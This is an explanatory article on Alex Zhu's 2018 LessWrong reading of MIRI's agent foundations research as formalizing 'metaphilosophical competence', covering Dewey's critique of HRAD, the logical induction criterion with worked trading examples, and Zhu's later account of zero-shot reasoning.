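# Alex Zhu's 2018 reading of MIRI's agent foundations research as formalizing metaphilosophy

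## Before April 2018: what MIRI was researching and why its purpose was disputed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the risks of artificial superintelligence, or AI that outthinks the best human minds in practically every field. For several years it worked mainly on agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on what it is to reason, decide and pursue goals well. MIRI did this research to prepare for building safe AI. The research produced theorems and open problems rather than software, and people outside MIRI disagreed about how anyone would eventually use them.

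In April 2018 Alex Zhu, who posts on the forum LessWrong as zhukeepa and had no MIRI affiliation, suggested that the research is best read as an attempt to formally specify "metaphilosophical competence". Zhu had not discussed this reading with MIRI. That month Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018), who ran a prize for work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want), gave Zhu's forum posts their $1,000 fifth prize, citing good framings and a surprising amount of good discussion.

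### The agenda and its problems

MIRI took up mathematics fairly late. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it ran yearly public conferences as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2012, then cut back on outreach and turned to research in 2013. In December 2014, *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced a paper by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein that set out the plan for this research, supported by six other papers. MIRI added "Agent Foundations" to the paper's title in 2016 to distinguish this agenda from a second one about machine learning.

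Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, start from three challenges: making an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying good goals, and keeping the agent cooperative while its programmers correct their mistakes. They thought reliability offered the most questions that people could work on right away. They titled that section "Highly Reliable Agent Designs", and people who later argued about the work's value usually called it HRAD. Much of it concerns the following problems.

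Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts a reasoner already knows. Suppose a ball is dropped into a box, where a complicated Rube Goldberg machine sends it out of one of two exits. Ordinary probability theory can describe a person who doesn't know which machine is in the box, but not one who has the full blueprint and still can't say where the ball will come out because tracing its path would take too long. The theory assumes that anyone who knows the facts also knows everything that follows from them. A reasoner checking a plan or a piece of software is nearly always in the second person's position.

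Soares and Fallenstein proposed to study this by assigning probabilities to sentences of formal logic. (One can write a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when the ball lands in the top chute.) The standard answer in the literature treats such an assignment as a probability distribution over complete, consistent theories, meaning all the ways of marking every sentence true or false without contradiction. No limited reasoner can do this, because it would have to complete all the deduction first to rule out every contradiction. In 2014, researchers did not yet know what a good approximation would look like. MIRI's best-known answer, logical induction, came later.

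Decision theory studies which of an agent's available actions is best. The obvious method is to work out what would happen after each action and choose the one with the best expected result. But a deterministic program in a deterministic world will take exactly one action, so evaluating any other action requires a counterfactual, which is a description of a world in which the program does something it doesn't in fact do.

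Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that reasons only about cause and effect treats the copy's move as fixed, because neither player can influence the other. Defecting then looks one point better whatever the copy does, so both defect and each gets 1. But identical programs cannot choose differently, so the only possible results are 2 each or 1 each, and cooperating is better. It is much less clear what to hold fixed when the opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or behaves the same way only 98% of the time. In 2014 nobody had a satisfactory general theory of these "logical counterfactuals".

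Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is the problem of trusting a successor smarter than oneself. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that existing techniques might show that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but that it is harder to vouch for an artificial general that has to run an entire war. An AI that designs a better AI faces the harder version. It cannot check what the successor will do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor on general grounds, and the natural argument is that the successor reasons as the AI does and the AI's reasoning is sound, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system of sufficient strength cannot prove its own consistency, and arguing from the premise "my reasoning is sound" leads to inconsistency.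 Soares and Fallenstein call this the Löbian obstacle.

### Two guesses about what the theories were for

A reader could understand all of this and still not know how it makes any actual AI safer. In *My take on agent foundations*, Zhu (2018) called it a misconception that the goal was to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broad human-level ability or better) with a decision theory module, a logical induction module and so on, which was a common guess.

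Well-informed readers made this guess too. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI researcher with a rival approach to alignment, wrote in a 2017 forum discussion that MIRI's traditional goal was to break thinking down into steps that people can describe explicitly and run on transistors, such as a step of logical deduction or an adjustment to the probability of a hypothesis. Another participant could think of nobody outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano did. In Christiano's description, the theory ends up inside the machine, though not quite as a set of modules.

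The agenda paper gives this guess some support, since Soares and Fallenstein write of looking for an agent architecture. They also say that a theory of reliable decision-making would help "even if it is too idealized to be directly implemented". They wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because its moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, do not follow necessarily from one another. In 1950 Shannon described the game in terms of trees and backtracking, which showed what an ideal solution would be. Nobody can build the full game tree, but without the idea of one, it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical chess program.

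The other guess was that MIRI wanted AI that came with a proof of safety. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), a LessWrong post that still used MIRI's old name, made an early complaint of roughly this kind. It urged the institute to develop stopgap safety measures for "heuristic" AI, which runs on rules of thumb, alongside "theoretical perfection", rather than rely entirely on the latter. The agenda paper also gave readers some grounds for this guess. In it, Soares and Fallenstein argue that no amount of testing is enough and that designers need a formal understanding of why a system should behave well. They add, when discussing Vingean reflection, that critical decisions may call for something akin to formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program has a stated property. They called program verification crucial for very reliable programs, but left it off their list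 of research topics mainly because plenty of people already worked on it.

MIRI tried to explain the purpose of its research. In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares, writing as So8res (2015), discussed the need to understand a powerful search process as well as test it. On its site, MIRI described the aim as having tools to inspect and analyze such processes before anyone deploys them. It drew an analogy with neural network researchers, who could have got quite far without probability theory but would then have lacked the means to understand modern algorithms. In its *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017), MIRI pointed readers to another account, in which Jessica Taylor set out the key motivations for HRAD. The argument continued, and in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) were still sorting out the competing cases for what they called one of the most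 controversial approaches in the field.

### Dewey's assessment and Soares's reply

The most careful outside attempt to work out the case came from a funder. Daniel Dewey led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, which had made a grant to MIRI in 2016 while stating strong reservations about its research. Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, described HRAD as an effort to describe reasoning and decision-making in a "complete, principled, and theoretically satisfying way". Dewey and colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for the work. The detailed versions persuaded few of them and didn't seem to capture MIRI's views, so Dewey fell back on a simple one:

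1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and decide don't know what they are doing, and will probably make lots of mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Without such a description, then, designers will probably make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe, and the right course is to reach a deep understanding first.

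Dewey accepted much of this, including that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. Dewey mainly doubted that HRAD could supply the missing understanding, having found no case where a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone fix or avoid a problem in a real one. The nearest precedent was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that learns and acts in any computable environment. It had inspired a couple of researchers but otherwise seemed to have had little practical use. Dewey also thought HRAD's concepts would probably not fit early advanced AI if it resembled the machine learning of 2017.

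Dewey also gave weight to how few AI researchers had taken up the work. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers had reviewed five of MIRI's papers, and on the whole they saw little potential in them for reducing risk. These reviews are weaker evidence than the number of professors suggests, because, as a commenter pointed out, the four advisers on the grant all had machine-learning backgrounds or favoured machine-learning approaches. Dewey's view of MIRI's decision theory is also a counterexample to judging work by its uptake, since the theory seemed to Dewey a significant step forward in philosophy even though it had won few advocates among philosophers.

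Dewey thought it more promising than HRAD to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, so that a very harmful decision could only result from a chain of steps that humans had endorsed. A commenter objected that this approach, largely Christiano's, might look better only because fewer people had tried to find flaws in it. Dewey partly agreed, but still found the arguments for Christiano's approach more solid, and had struggled to understand any case for HRAD more nuanced than the basic one.

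Dewey gave HRAD about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI if it matured and little other alignment research took place. Allowing for other research, Dewey lowered the estimate to about 10%. That was still enough for Dewey to want some of the work to continue, since hardly anyone else would fund it.

Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, replied under Dewey's post that the summary was decent but the third step needed rewording. The worry was that many intuitively small mistakes early in the design process make the resulting system extremely difficult to align. Soares's example was the early-1970s decision to have programs in the language C mark the end of a piece of text with a zero byte instead of storing the text's length at the front. The choice must have looked minor, but a program that misjudges where a text ends can read or overwrite memory it should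 never touch, and decades later the choice was still a major source of security holes.

Soares also said that AGI code need not be free of bugs, or "literally proven-safe", to be worth running. He said a serious flaw was more likely to leave the system not working, or so plainly misaligned that its developers could see they must not deploy it, than to cause a catastrophe. A careful team would then be stuck, knowing that something was wrong but unable to fix it in a reasonable time. This is quite different from Dewey's third step, in which a minor error leads straight to disaster, and it rules out the strong form of the guess about proofs.

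It also bears on the guess about modules. Soares hoped that a good model of reasoning under logical uncertainty would be useful the way Bayesian justifications, arguments from the rules of probability, already are in machine learning. They explain why a method should work, even if the method looks nothing like the theory.

Soares could not neatly link each problem to a danger that solving it would remove. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world must cope with it, and developers will want to understand how the system does so, not because MIRI foresaw one particular accident. Dewey found this confusing, since Soares had also said that MIRI often concentrated on failures that were easy to foresee. MIRI's side replied that the research should help with many known kinds of failure at once, "in a gestalt way". That may well be true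 of basic science in general, but it left outsiders free to propose a more definite purpose.

### What "metaphilosophy" already meant

Before Zhu used the word "metaphilosophy", people on LessWrong associated it with Wei Dai. The interviewer in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* introduces Dai as a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and cryptocurrency. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai (2010) used the term for the questions of what philosophy is, how people practise it, and how to program an AI to do it. Dai thought that anyone building a "Friendly" AI, the forum's older term for a safe and beneficial one, would have to solve either most of the outstanding problems of philosophy or metaphilosophy itself, and that metaphilosophy looked slightly easier.

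Under this distinction, a machine can be highly intelligent but unable to philosophize. Dai's example is an agent that follows Bayesian probability from a fixed starting assumption about which worlds are likely. If the assumption is wrong, the agent cannot notice. Humans have noticed such errors, and Dai found it mysterious that evolution gave them this ability.

Dai (2013), in *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*, turned this into a choice among three designs. Builders of a "normative" AI solve the philosophical problems themselves and code in the answers, so they must anticipate every problem the AI will meet. A "black-box metaphilosophical" AI consults human philosophers' minds without its builders understanding what those minds are doing, which makes it hard to test. A "white-box metaphilosophical" AI requires its builders to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to write it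 as an algorithm. Dai thought the white-box design was perhaps the most promising but was not optimistic about it either, because there was no visible progress and hardly anyone had tried.

MIRI's topics are closely related to Dai's. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2023) recalled getting from one to the other by asking where each theory comes from. Probability theory seemed to rest on decision theory, and decision theory seemed to come from philosophers doing philosophy, which led Dai to ask what philosophers are doing.

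## April 2018: Zhu's claim and its test case, logical induction

Zhu came to metaphilosophy differently from Dai, by asking whom one could trust with enormous power. In an April 2018 post, Zhu imagined a button that makes any person one names a quadrillion times more powerful. That person would think much faster, be more intelligent and have far more resources, enough to easily overpower everyone else. Zhu thought that some choices would be catastrophic, even though almost all the candidates care about humanity's future. An angsty teenager might kill everyone, and so might a naive negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering.

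People with better intentions could still fall into an epistemic pit, Zhu's term for a badly wrong conclusion that a reasoner takes a huge or infinite time to abandon. They might also do something irreversible, perhaps unknowingly, such as building a superintelligence without appreciating the risks or rearranging society so that it stays in a pit forever. Humanity had not obviously fallen into a permanent pit so far, Zhu thought, because no single ideology had dominated the world. A person with decisive power over everyone else would have much less reason to listen to people who disagreed.

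Zhu used "metaphilosophical competence" for whatever lets a reasoner avoid both pits and irreversible catastrophes, a usage that readers soon disputed. A competent reasoner would work out fairly quickly how to reach true beliefs, and would care about doing so. Intelligence does not guarantee this competence. Zhu's example was Clippy, the forum's stock superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. Clippy, too, would want any more powerful successor to avoid pits, but it might not realize how important this was until it had already built one with different goals.

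A reasoner with partial competence could perhaps get by if it used its new power only to work out what full competence is and then build a successor that provably has it. Zhu doubted it would have enough time, because someone who has to deal with nuclear threats and synthetic viruses in the meantime may turn to a stronger AI before the philosophy is ready.

### How many people would pass

Zhu guessed that fewer than 100 people would have a better than even chance of avoiding irreversible catastrophe after someone pressed the button for them, and would not have been surprised if the number were below ten, or even zero. Zhu held these intuitions weakly, but suspected that the number was a major crux in the wider disagreement about AI safety. People who think that many would pass should expect approaches based on machine learning to lead to safe AI, while those who think that practically nobody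 would pass should prioritize work like agent foundations.

The link seems to be that a system trained on human judgement applies human reasoning with far more power. Learning that reasoning from examples may be good enough if it stays reliable when applied that way. Otherwise, a faithful copy will have the same flaws, and somebody has to work out what good reasoning is first.

The replies ranged from nobody to nearly everybody, partly because people were answering different questions. One commenter expected everyone to go mad from solitude, but thought that perhaps 90% of adults, if kept sane, would be good at achieving their goals. Those goals might include a permanent authoritarian regime, which Zhu counted as a catastrophe. Another commenter objected that the experiment doesn't separate bad values from bad reasoning, and that extra power might fix only the reasoning. Zhu thought the two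 are hard to separate in people. For example, a man may be selfish because he believes everyone else is, and so never try the generosity that would prove him wrong. The commenter replied that this theory of human psychology may not carry over to AI, since a paperclip maximizer can reason perfectly well and still pursue paperclips. If so, people who agree about the button could still disagree about AI.

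A commenter raised a more damaging objection, asking why an ordinary person with this power should do so much worse than the status quo. Society might arrive at good answers because many people produce ideas and the rest adopt the best ones, because better views win out in competition, or because each generation starts with less baggage than the last. The commenter thought that more than 10% of people would endorse whichever explanation is right and use their power accordingly. More than 1% would simply let the world continue deliberating as it does now, and many of them would also make easy improvements such as preventing nuclear war. In 2018, 1% of the world's population was over 75 million people, compared with Zhu's 100.

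In an earlier version of this argument, the commenter had pointed out that many people would in effect give the power up. Zhu conceded in reply that the 100th-best person would probably improve on the status quo, but expected the 1,000th to lead the world into catastrophe. If a religious leader received the power, Zhu thought it more likely than not that the whole world would stay religious forever. Zhu also wouldn't trust anyone to make enough philosophical progress after the change without starting from a strong base.

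This explains how someone who uses the power to settle philosophical questions could go wrong, but not how someone who leaves those questions to everybody else could. Zhu also said that the status quo looked bad. If the world is probably heading for catastrophe anyway, a person who keeps it on course fails Zhu's test. But then the low number reflects the state of the world more than the quality of human reasoning, and we can learn little from it about how much philosophy an AI needs. An AI, like that person, could leave the hard questions open.

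### From pits to formal specifications

One reader asked how anybody would know if humanity were already in an epistemic pit, since from the inside it looks just like a correct conclusion. Slavery came up as an example, because most people in 1600 would have dismissed any visitor who told them it was wrong. Another reader replied that slavery was a moral error and so couldn't be an epistemic pit. Zhu answered the original question jokingly, saying it would be great to have sound principles for telling pits from correct conclusions.

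In *My take on agent foundations*, Zhu reads MIRI's research as a search for such principles, stated as formal specifications. These would give an exact meaning to questions that people now understand only vaguely, such as whether an agent will fall into pits, take low-impact actions or avoid catastrophes. Zhu compares this to the formal definition of a mathematical proof, which significantly advanced the philosophy of mathematics as well as logic.

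Zhu also wanted to use the specifications to check particular systems, which drew a separate objection. These systems needn't contain any of MIRI's mathematics. They could consist of deep neural networks that nobody can read, since people can still prove useful things about a system that is hard to inspect. Zhu mentioned ALBA, Christiano's proposal in which a fast AI system repeatedly learns to imitate a slower and more capable one. A formal specification might help guarantee that each imitation remains aligned.

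Zhu's case study was logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to sentences of logic. Zhu thought the important part was the logical induction criterion, a condition that the method's algorithm satisfies, and that the algorithm mainly served to show that the criterion can be met. In Zhu's view, critics were focusing on the wrong part when they complained that the algorithm needs far too much computation to be usable. Zhu expected the reasoning of a real aligned AGI to meet the criterion without looking much like the algorithm.

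*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced the method, provides good support for this view. It lists 17 properties that people had wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. No reasoner can have all of them. For instance, one attractive proposal is that a reasoner should approach certainty about a general statement as it sees more and more instances confirmed, but no computable method can do this and also end up with logically consistent beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to have just two of the properties, being computable and hard to exploit, and then proved that ten more follow. They call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", which is roughly what Zhu's reading would lead one to expect.

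### What the criterion requires

The criterion treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a sentence a probability of 60% must buy and sell its shares at 60 cents that day. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems, much as a community of mathematicians might submit machine-checked proofs to a database.

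A trader is a strategy that places orders based on the date and the history of prices. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time needed to compute its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Its orders must also vary continuously with prices. Without this rule, the market could break down over a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, leaving no price at which it stays out of the market. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

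To decide whether a trader is beating the market, one values its holdings each day under every assignment of true and false consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner a logical inductor if it satisfies the logical induction criterion, meaning that no efficiently computable trader exploits its prices. They prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. Their algorithm pools the orders of more and more traders each day and looks for prices at which the pooled trader would neither buy nor sell.

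Suppose a reasoner always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, and the deductive process proves it on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day can be down by at most $4.50 before the proof. After that, every share is worth a dollar. By day 1,000 the trader has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000, and the profit keeps growing, so the reasoner fails the criterion.

A reasoner also fails the criterion if it is too slow to notice patterns. Suppose a slow computer program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. For any given input, the sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, but proving it means running the program. If a reasoner prices each of these sentences at 60 cents until its proof appears, and then at a dollar, a trader can buy one share, wait for the proof and move on to the next sentence. The trader makes 40 cents a round, or 40 dollars after 100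 rounds, without ever risking more than 60 cents. To satisfy the criterion, a reasoner must move its prices towards a dollar well before the proofs appear. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors do this for any infinite sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write out, however long the proofs take.

### Testing Zhu's equivalence

Zhu claimed that the criterion is a "necessary AND sufficient condition" for not getting stuck in any epistemic pit in the limit. The idea is that if a reasoner is stuck in a pit forever, its prices contain a pattern that some trader could exploit forever. One could then replace the vague question of whether a system avoids permanent pits with the exact question of whether it satisfies the criterion.

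Zhu's claim holds for any single sentence that the deductive process eventually settles. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for every sentence converges, and that the limit is a dollar if the sentence is provable and zero if it is refutable. As Zhu says, a reasoner who stays wrong about "1+1=2" is in a permanent pit and also loses money without limit.

It doesn't work for sentences that are never settled. For these, Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that the limiting price lies strictly between zero and a dollar. Their example is the sentence saying that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is consistent, which those axioms cannot prove. A logical inductor that learns from the axioms comes to expect that any particular search for a contradiction will fail, however long it runs. But it never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent,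 and the criterion doesn't require it to consider this likely. If the price of a share in the consistency sentence settles at one cent, a trader who buys one every day makes no profit, because no proof ever arrives to show that the shares are worth anything, and the possible loss grows by a cent a day. The reasoner can therefore remain badly wrong forever without anyone exploiting it.

In Zhu's defence, no computable and consistent reasoner could learn every true generalization from its instances, so it may be unfair to blame the criterion for this. But the pits Zhu feared were mostly religious and ideological. Logical inductors can learn from observations as well as from proofs, and in the limit they predict data about as well as a standard mathematical ideal of inductive reasoning. That would help with a belief that keeps leading to false predictions. However, many religious and moral beliefs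 lead to few checkable predictions, and nobody expects a proof, so they look much more like the unsettled sentence than like "1+1=2".

Because the criterion considers only efficient traders, a reasoner may also satisfy it while continuing to miss a pattern that takes exponential time to spot. The reasoner corrects its price for each sentence that fits the pattern once the proof arrives, but it may never learn to predict the next one. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on logical induction, polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. A stricter limit on the traders would give quicker but less capable reasoners, and a looser limit would give slower but more capable ones. What counts as a permanent pit would then depend on a choice made largely for mathematical convenience.

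The criterion isn't necessary either. The reasoner who prices those sentences about the program at 60 cents corrects each mistake as soon as the proof appears, so none of its wrong beliefs about them lasts forever. It still fails the criterion. Zhu could reply that the pattern of mistakes is itself a pit, since the reasoner never learns that sentences of this kind turn out to be true. That is a reasonable use of the word, but if a pit is any pattern that a trader can exploit, the equivalence is true by definition and we learn nothing from it about the pits in the thought experiment.

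Even this reply doesn't cover a reasoner whose beliefs never settle. Suppose its price for some sentence swings between 30 and 70 cents forever. A trader can buy at 30, sell at 70 and gain 40 cents on every swing, so the reasoner fails the criterion even though it isn't stuck in a conclusion.

A weaker claim holds: a logical inductor cannot go on forever making a mistake that proofs keep exposing and an efficient trader can recognize. A few years earlier, no one could have said this much precisely about good reasoning under logical uncertainty. But the result holds only in the limit, and Zhu's definition of a pit included conclusions that last a huge but finite time. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could ruin a logical inductor's beliefs on the 23rd day by setting every price to zero, and it would still be a logical inductor. The same is true of any finite number of days. They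 also put no bound on how long a logical inductor may take to learn a pattern. An AI could therefore satisfy the criterion and still do something irreversible on day 23, which was Zhu's other fear.

This also makes the criterion awkward as a test for real systems. Any finite record of prices could be the start of a logical inductor or of a market that traders will exploit forever, so watching a system can never show whether it satisfies the criterion. Developers would need a mathematical argument based on how the system works, and even a successful one would not show how well the system reasons during the years they use it.

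## April to July 2018: the replies and Zhu's second version

One commenter on *My take on agent foundations* objected to the term "metaphilosophical competence", and Zhu partly conceded the point. Another objected to the purpose that Zhu attributed to MIRI. Nobody in the thread responded to Zhu's claim that the logical induction criterion is equivalent to avoiding permanent pits. In July, Zhu published a second version of the reading, which relied even more on the disputed purpose.

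### The word

The first commenter used "metaphilosophy" much as Dai had, to mean the study of philosophy itself. In this sense, someone with metaphilosophical competence is good at metaphilosophy, and could perhaps work out how to teach an AI to philosophize. MIRI's researchers, by contrast, were doing philosophy themselves when they worked on decision theory or logical uncertainty, to improve reasoning in general. The commenter thought MIRI could solve every open problem on its agenda and still be unable to build an AI that was any good at philosophy.

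The commenter asked whether Zhu really meant a mixture of rationality and philosophical competence, in which case MIRI was formalizing part of it. Zhu agreed, and explained that the term had originally been "rationality", until people complained that the word already had too many meanings. But Zhu also suspected that the abilities blur together, so that anyone sufficiently good at any one of rationality, philosophy or metaphilosophy would be sufficiently good at all three.

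Zhu argued that a good enough philosopher will be good at metaphilosophy, since it is a kind of philosophy, and will also figure out what it means to act rationally and then do it. The step from rationality to philosophy is less obvious. To explain it, Zhu treated philosophy as a special case of science, in which the data are people's intuitions about what a concept should mean and the theories are definitions meant to fit them. Because the data are sparse and noisy, a philosopher has to avoid being confused by words, which for Zhu mostly means knowing which intuitions to count. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, and deontology, which judges them by duties, each fit a good share of our moral intuitions, but Zhu thought both left much to be desired.

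Logical induction, another of Zhu's examples, fits the description well, since the algorithm has most of the properties people had wanted. But Garrabrant and colleagues had the advantage that mathematicians could prove some of the desired properties conflict, so everyone knew that some intuitions had to be given up. Moral philosophers rarely have such proofs when they disagree about which intuitions are noise.

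Zhu thought people disagreed about philosophy mainly because most of them were extremely confused about it. Zhu also thought a sufficiently rational AGI would probably experience philosophy as a variant of science, and found it hard to imagine one getting confused over theology.

The commenter found the general idea plausible but wasn't convinced by the arguments, objecting that a person might discover an algorithm for doing philosophy but be unable to run it efficiently, or might know what is rational without being moved by it. As an example, the commenter took a robot from an old forum essay, which shoots at anything blue, and imagined adding a philosophy module connected only to a speaker. The robot could lecture on rational action while it kept shooting.

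The commenter also asked where the intuitions come from. People's intuitions differ, and having good ones seems to be an important part of being a good philosopher, but rationality doesn't obviously provide them. The commenter did not think confusion explains why philosophers disagree, either. Other disciplines leave their hardest foundational questions to philosophy, where no set of foundations satisfies everyone, so an opponent can always challenge a theory's assumptions.

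This point about intuitions is the most serious for Zhu's reading. If rationality included philosophical competence, MIRI would formalize everything Zhu cared about by formalizing rationality. Otherwise, an AI could meet every specification on MIRI's agenda and still start from intuitions that lead it into the moral and religious pits Zhu feared. Zhu admitted the argument was "plausibly wrong" and asked for a better term. The commenter couldn't think of one that didn't sound awkward, and suggested Zhu explain the term at the top of each post.

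### The purpose

Zhu had written that MIRI aimed to clarify vague notions and to verify formally that a system has the desired properties. The second commenter agreed that clarity was a key motivation but denied that verification was. The commenter said that nobody at MIRI meant to use the logical induction criterion to check a system for errors in reasoning. The point was to better understand what good reasoning is, so that developers aren't "flying blind" when they build something that reasons.

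Nobody in the thread claimed to speak for MIRI, and the commenter qualified their account of logical induction with "as I understand it". But they quoted the 2017 reply to Dewey in which Soares, then MIRI's executive director, played down proofs of safety. That reply is good evidence that Zhu had given verification too large a role.

The commenter compared AI researchers to people who want to build a space rocket before anyone has developed calculus or orbital mechanics. With enough trial and error, and enough explosives, they may eventually get something off the planet, but they need basic research if they want the rocket to work the first time. The main benefit of calculus is that it lets them understand what they are doing, though it also helps them verify that the parts will work.

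The analogy explains how a theory can be useful even if nobody uses it to prove anything about a real system. It also makes it much less important that watching a system can never show whether it satisfies the criterion. The analogy's weakness is that an engineer can use calculus to work out how much fuel a particular rocket needs, while in 2018 nobody could use logical induction to work out anything comparable about a particular AI. The commenter assumed that the theory would eventually apply to real designs, which Dewey had doubted.

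Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, the first author of the logical induction paper, made a related case for mathematics that summer in the post *Optimization Amplifies*. Rohin Shah, a PhD student at Berkeley who had started the *Alignment Newsletter* that year (according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists), summarized it in issue #13 (Shah 2018). Garrabrant argued that the field needs mathematicians, whose special skill is telling 99.99% from 100%, even though a 99.99% chance that an AI is aligned would be a huge success. His reason was that strong optimization can make very unlikely things nearly certain. A single number drawn from a bell curve has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of lying more than four standard deviations above the average, but the largest of a million draws almost certainly will. In the same way, a powerful search may find a flaw that random testing would almost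 never reveal.

This argument, like the rocket analogy, is about understanding, since Garrabrant wasn't asking for 100% certainty that an AI is aligned. Shah thought he agreed about superintelligence, but pointed out that humans keep each other in check fairly well without deeply understanding how people work. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that software needs the same kind of protection against human attackers as against superhuman ones. But failures usually do much less harm when the attackers are human.

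### Zero-shot reasoning

Zhu won one of the five prizes that Mowshowitz and Slepnev awarded from 37 entries, then thought more about MIRI's agenda and published another reading of it on 1 July, again saying that the views were not MIRI's. LessWrong's moderators later featured ("curated") this post.

The new version is about zero-shot reasoning, which Zhu defined as the ability to do reasoning of any novelty and complexity with justified high confidence that it is sound. The name comes from machine learning, where a zero-shot learner performs a task without having seen any examples of it. One commenter thought "one-shot" made more sense for getting something right in one attempt, but Zhu had in mind zero failed attempts. Shah gives the example of an AI that observes Earth for one day and then builds a spacecraft that lands on Mars.

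People mostly do what Zhu called few-shot reasoning, which means getting something new and complicated right after a few tries. They have put rockets into space, but many exploded first, and big software projects invariably have critical bugs. Pure mathematics is an exception. A mathematician can combine a few axioms in very novel ways and still be confident in the result, especially if a program such as Coq has checked the proof. Programmers could in principle write an operating system as complex as Windows this way, verifying each component and each combination of components to rule out whole classes of bugs without running the code.

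Zhu wanted to extend formal verification from mathematics and software to real-world plans, such as building a rocket or getting rich. Formalization would let a computer check whether a line of reasoning is sound. It wouldn't provide certainty, because the world is unpredictable and even a mathematical proof depends on its axioms and on the program that checks it. Zhu called it a common misconception that MIRI was after 100% certainty. On Zhu's reading, MIRI's work on logical uncertainty, counterfactuals and Vingean reflection would help to formalize reasoning about real-world plans.

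Verification had therefore become more central to Zhu's account since April, even though the second commenter had rejected it as a motive. Zhu had first presented it as one of two aims, and as something people would apply to an AI. By July it was the model for good reasoning, and an AI would have to apply it to its own plans and successors. Zhu's account still overlaps with the commenter's, since the rocket builders in the commenter's analogy also wanted to succeed on the first try.

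The July version better addresses Zhu's worry about irreversible mistakes, since the goal of zero-shot reasoning is to get things right the first time. However, logical induction, Zhu's main example in April, fits the July version less well. The logical induction criterion guarantees nothing about any finite number of days, so satisfying it is no reason to trust a reasoner's first attempt.

### Why being careful might not be enough

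Zhu saw a difference between being able to prove, under plausible assumptions, that a plan will work and failing to find an error after thinking very hard. For Zhu, this difference remained even with the obvious alternative of extreme caution, such as having the equivalent of a billion people study the plan, think of unusual cases and try to break it. Zhu noted that the *Annals of Mathematics* once accepted a paper proving a result and another proving its negation. Intel relied on human judgement for its Pentium chips, which turned out to make mistakes in division, and now uses formal verification.

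Zhu also gave the example of a plan with 20 parts, all of which must work. If its designers are right that each part has a 99.9% chance of working, the plan should succeed about 98% of the time (0.999²⁰). But if they have overlooked something in three of the parts, and those have only an 80% chance, the plan's chance of success drops to about 50% (0.999¹⁷ × 0.8³). For a plan with 100 parts and the same proportion of weak ones, it would be about 3%.

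The calculation assumes that the parts fail independently. Zhu said explicitly that it covers only plans that must succeed without iteration, where nobody can fix anything once the plan is under way. If the designers could notice failures and try each failed part once more, with the same 80% chance, each part would work 96% of the time and the 20-part plan would succeed about 44% of the time. The plan's chances therefore depend heavily on whether people could notice and fix an advanced AI's mistakes.

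A proof also helps only with the cases its assumptions cover. Intel can define correct division exactly, but nobody can define nearly as precisely what it means for an AI to share its makers' goals. If the three overlooked problems are in the assumptions, a proof won't reveal them either.

### Recursive self-improvement

Zhu thought people would most likely end up building an AGI that improves itself recursively, by building better versions that do the same. In Zhu's version, this process takes less than a year and ends with something close to the best possible algorithms for intelligence. Anyone who builds a far more powerful successor wants to be sure it has the right goals, and in a long chain of successors, each one has to be this careful about the next. This is Vingean reflection again, and it is the strongest link between the July post and MIRI's agenda.

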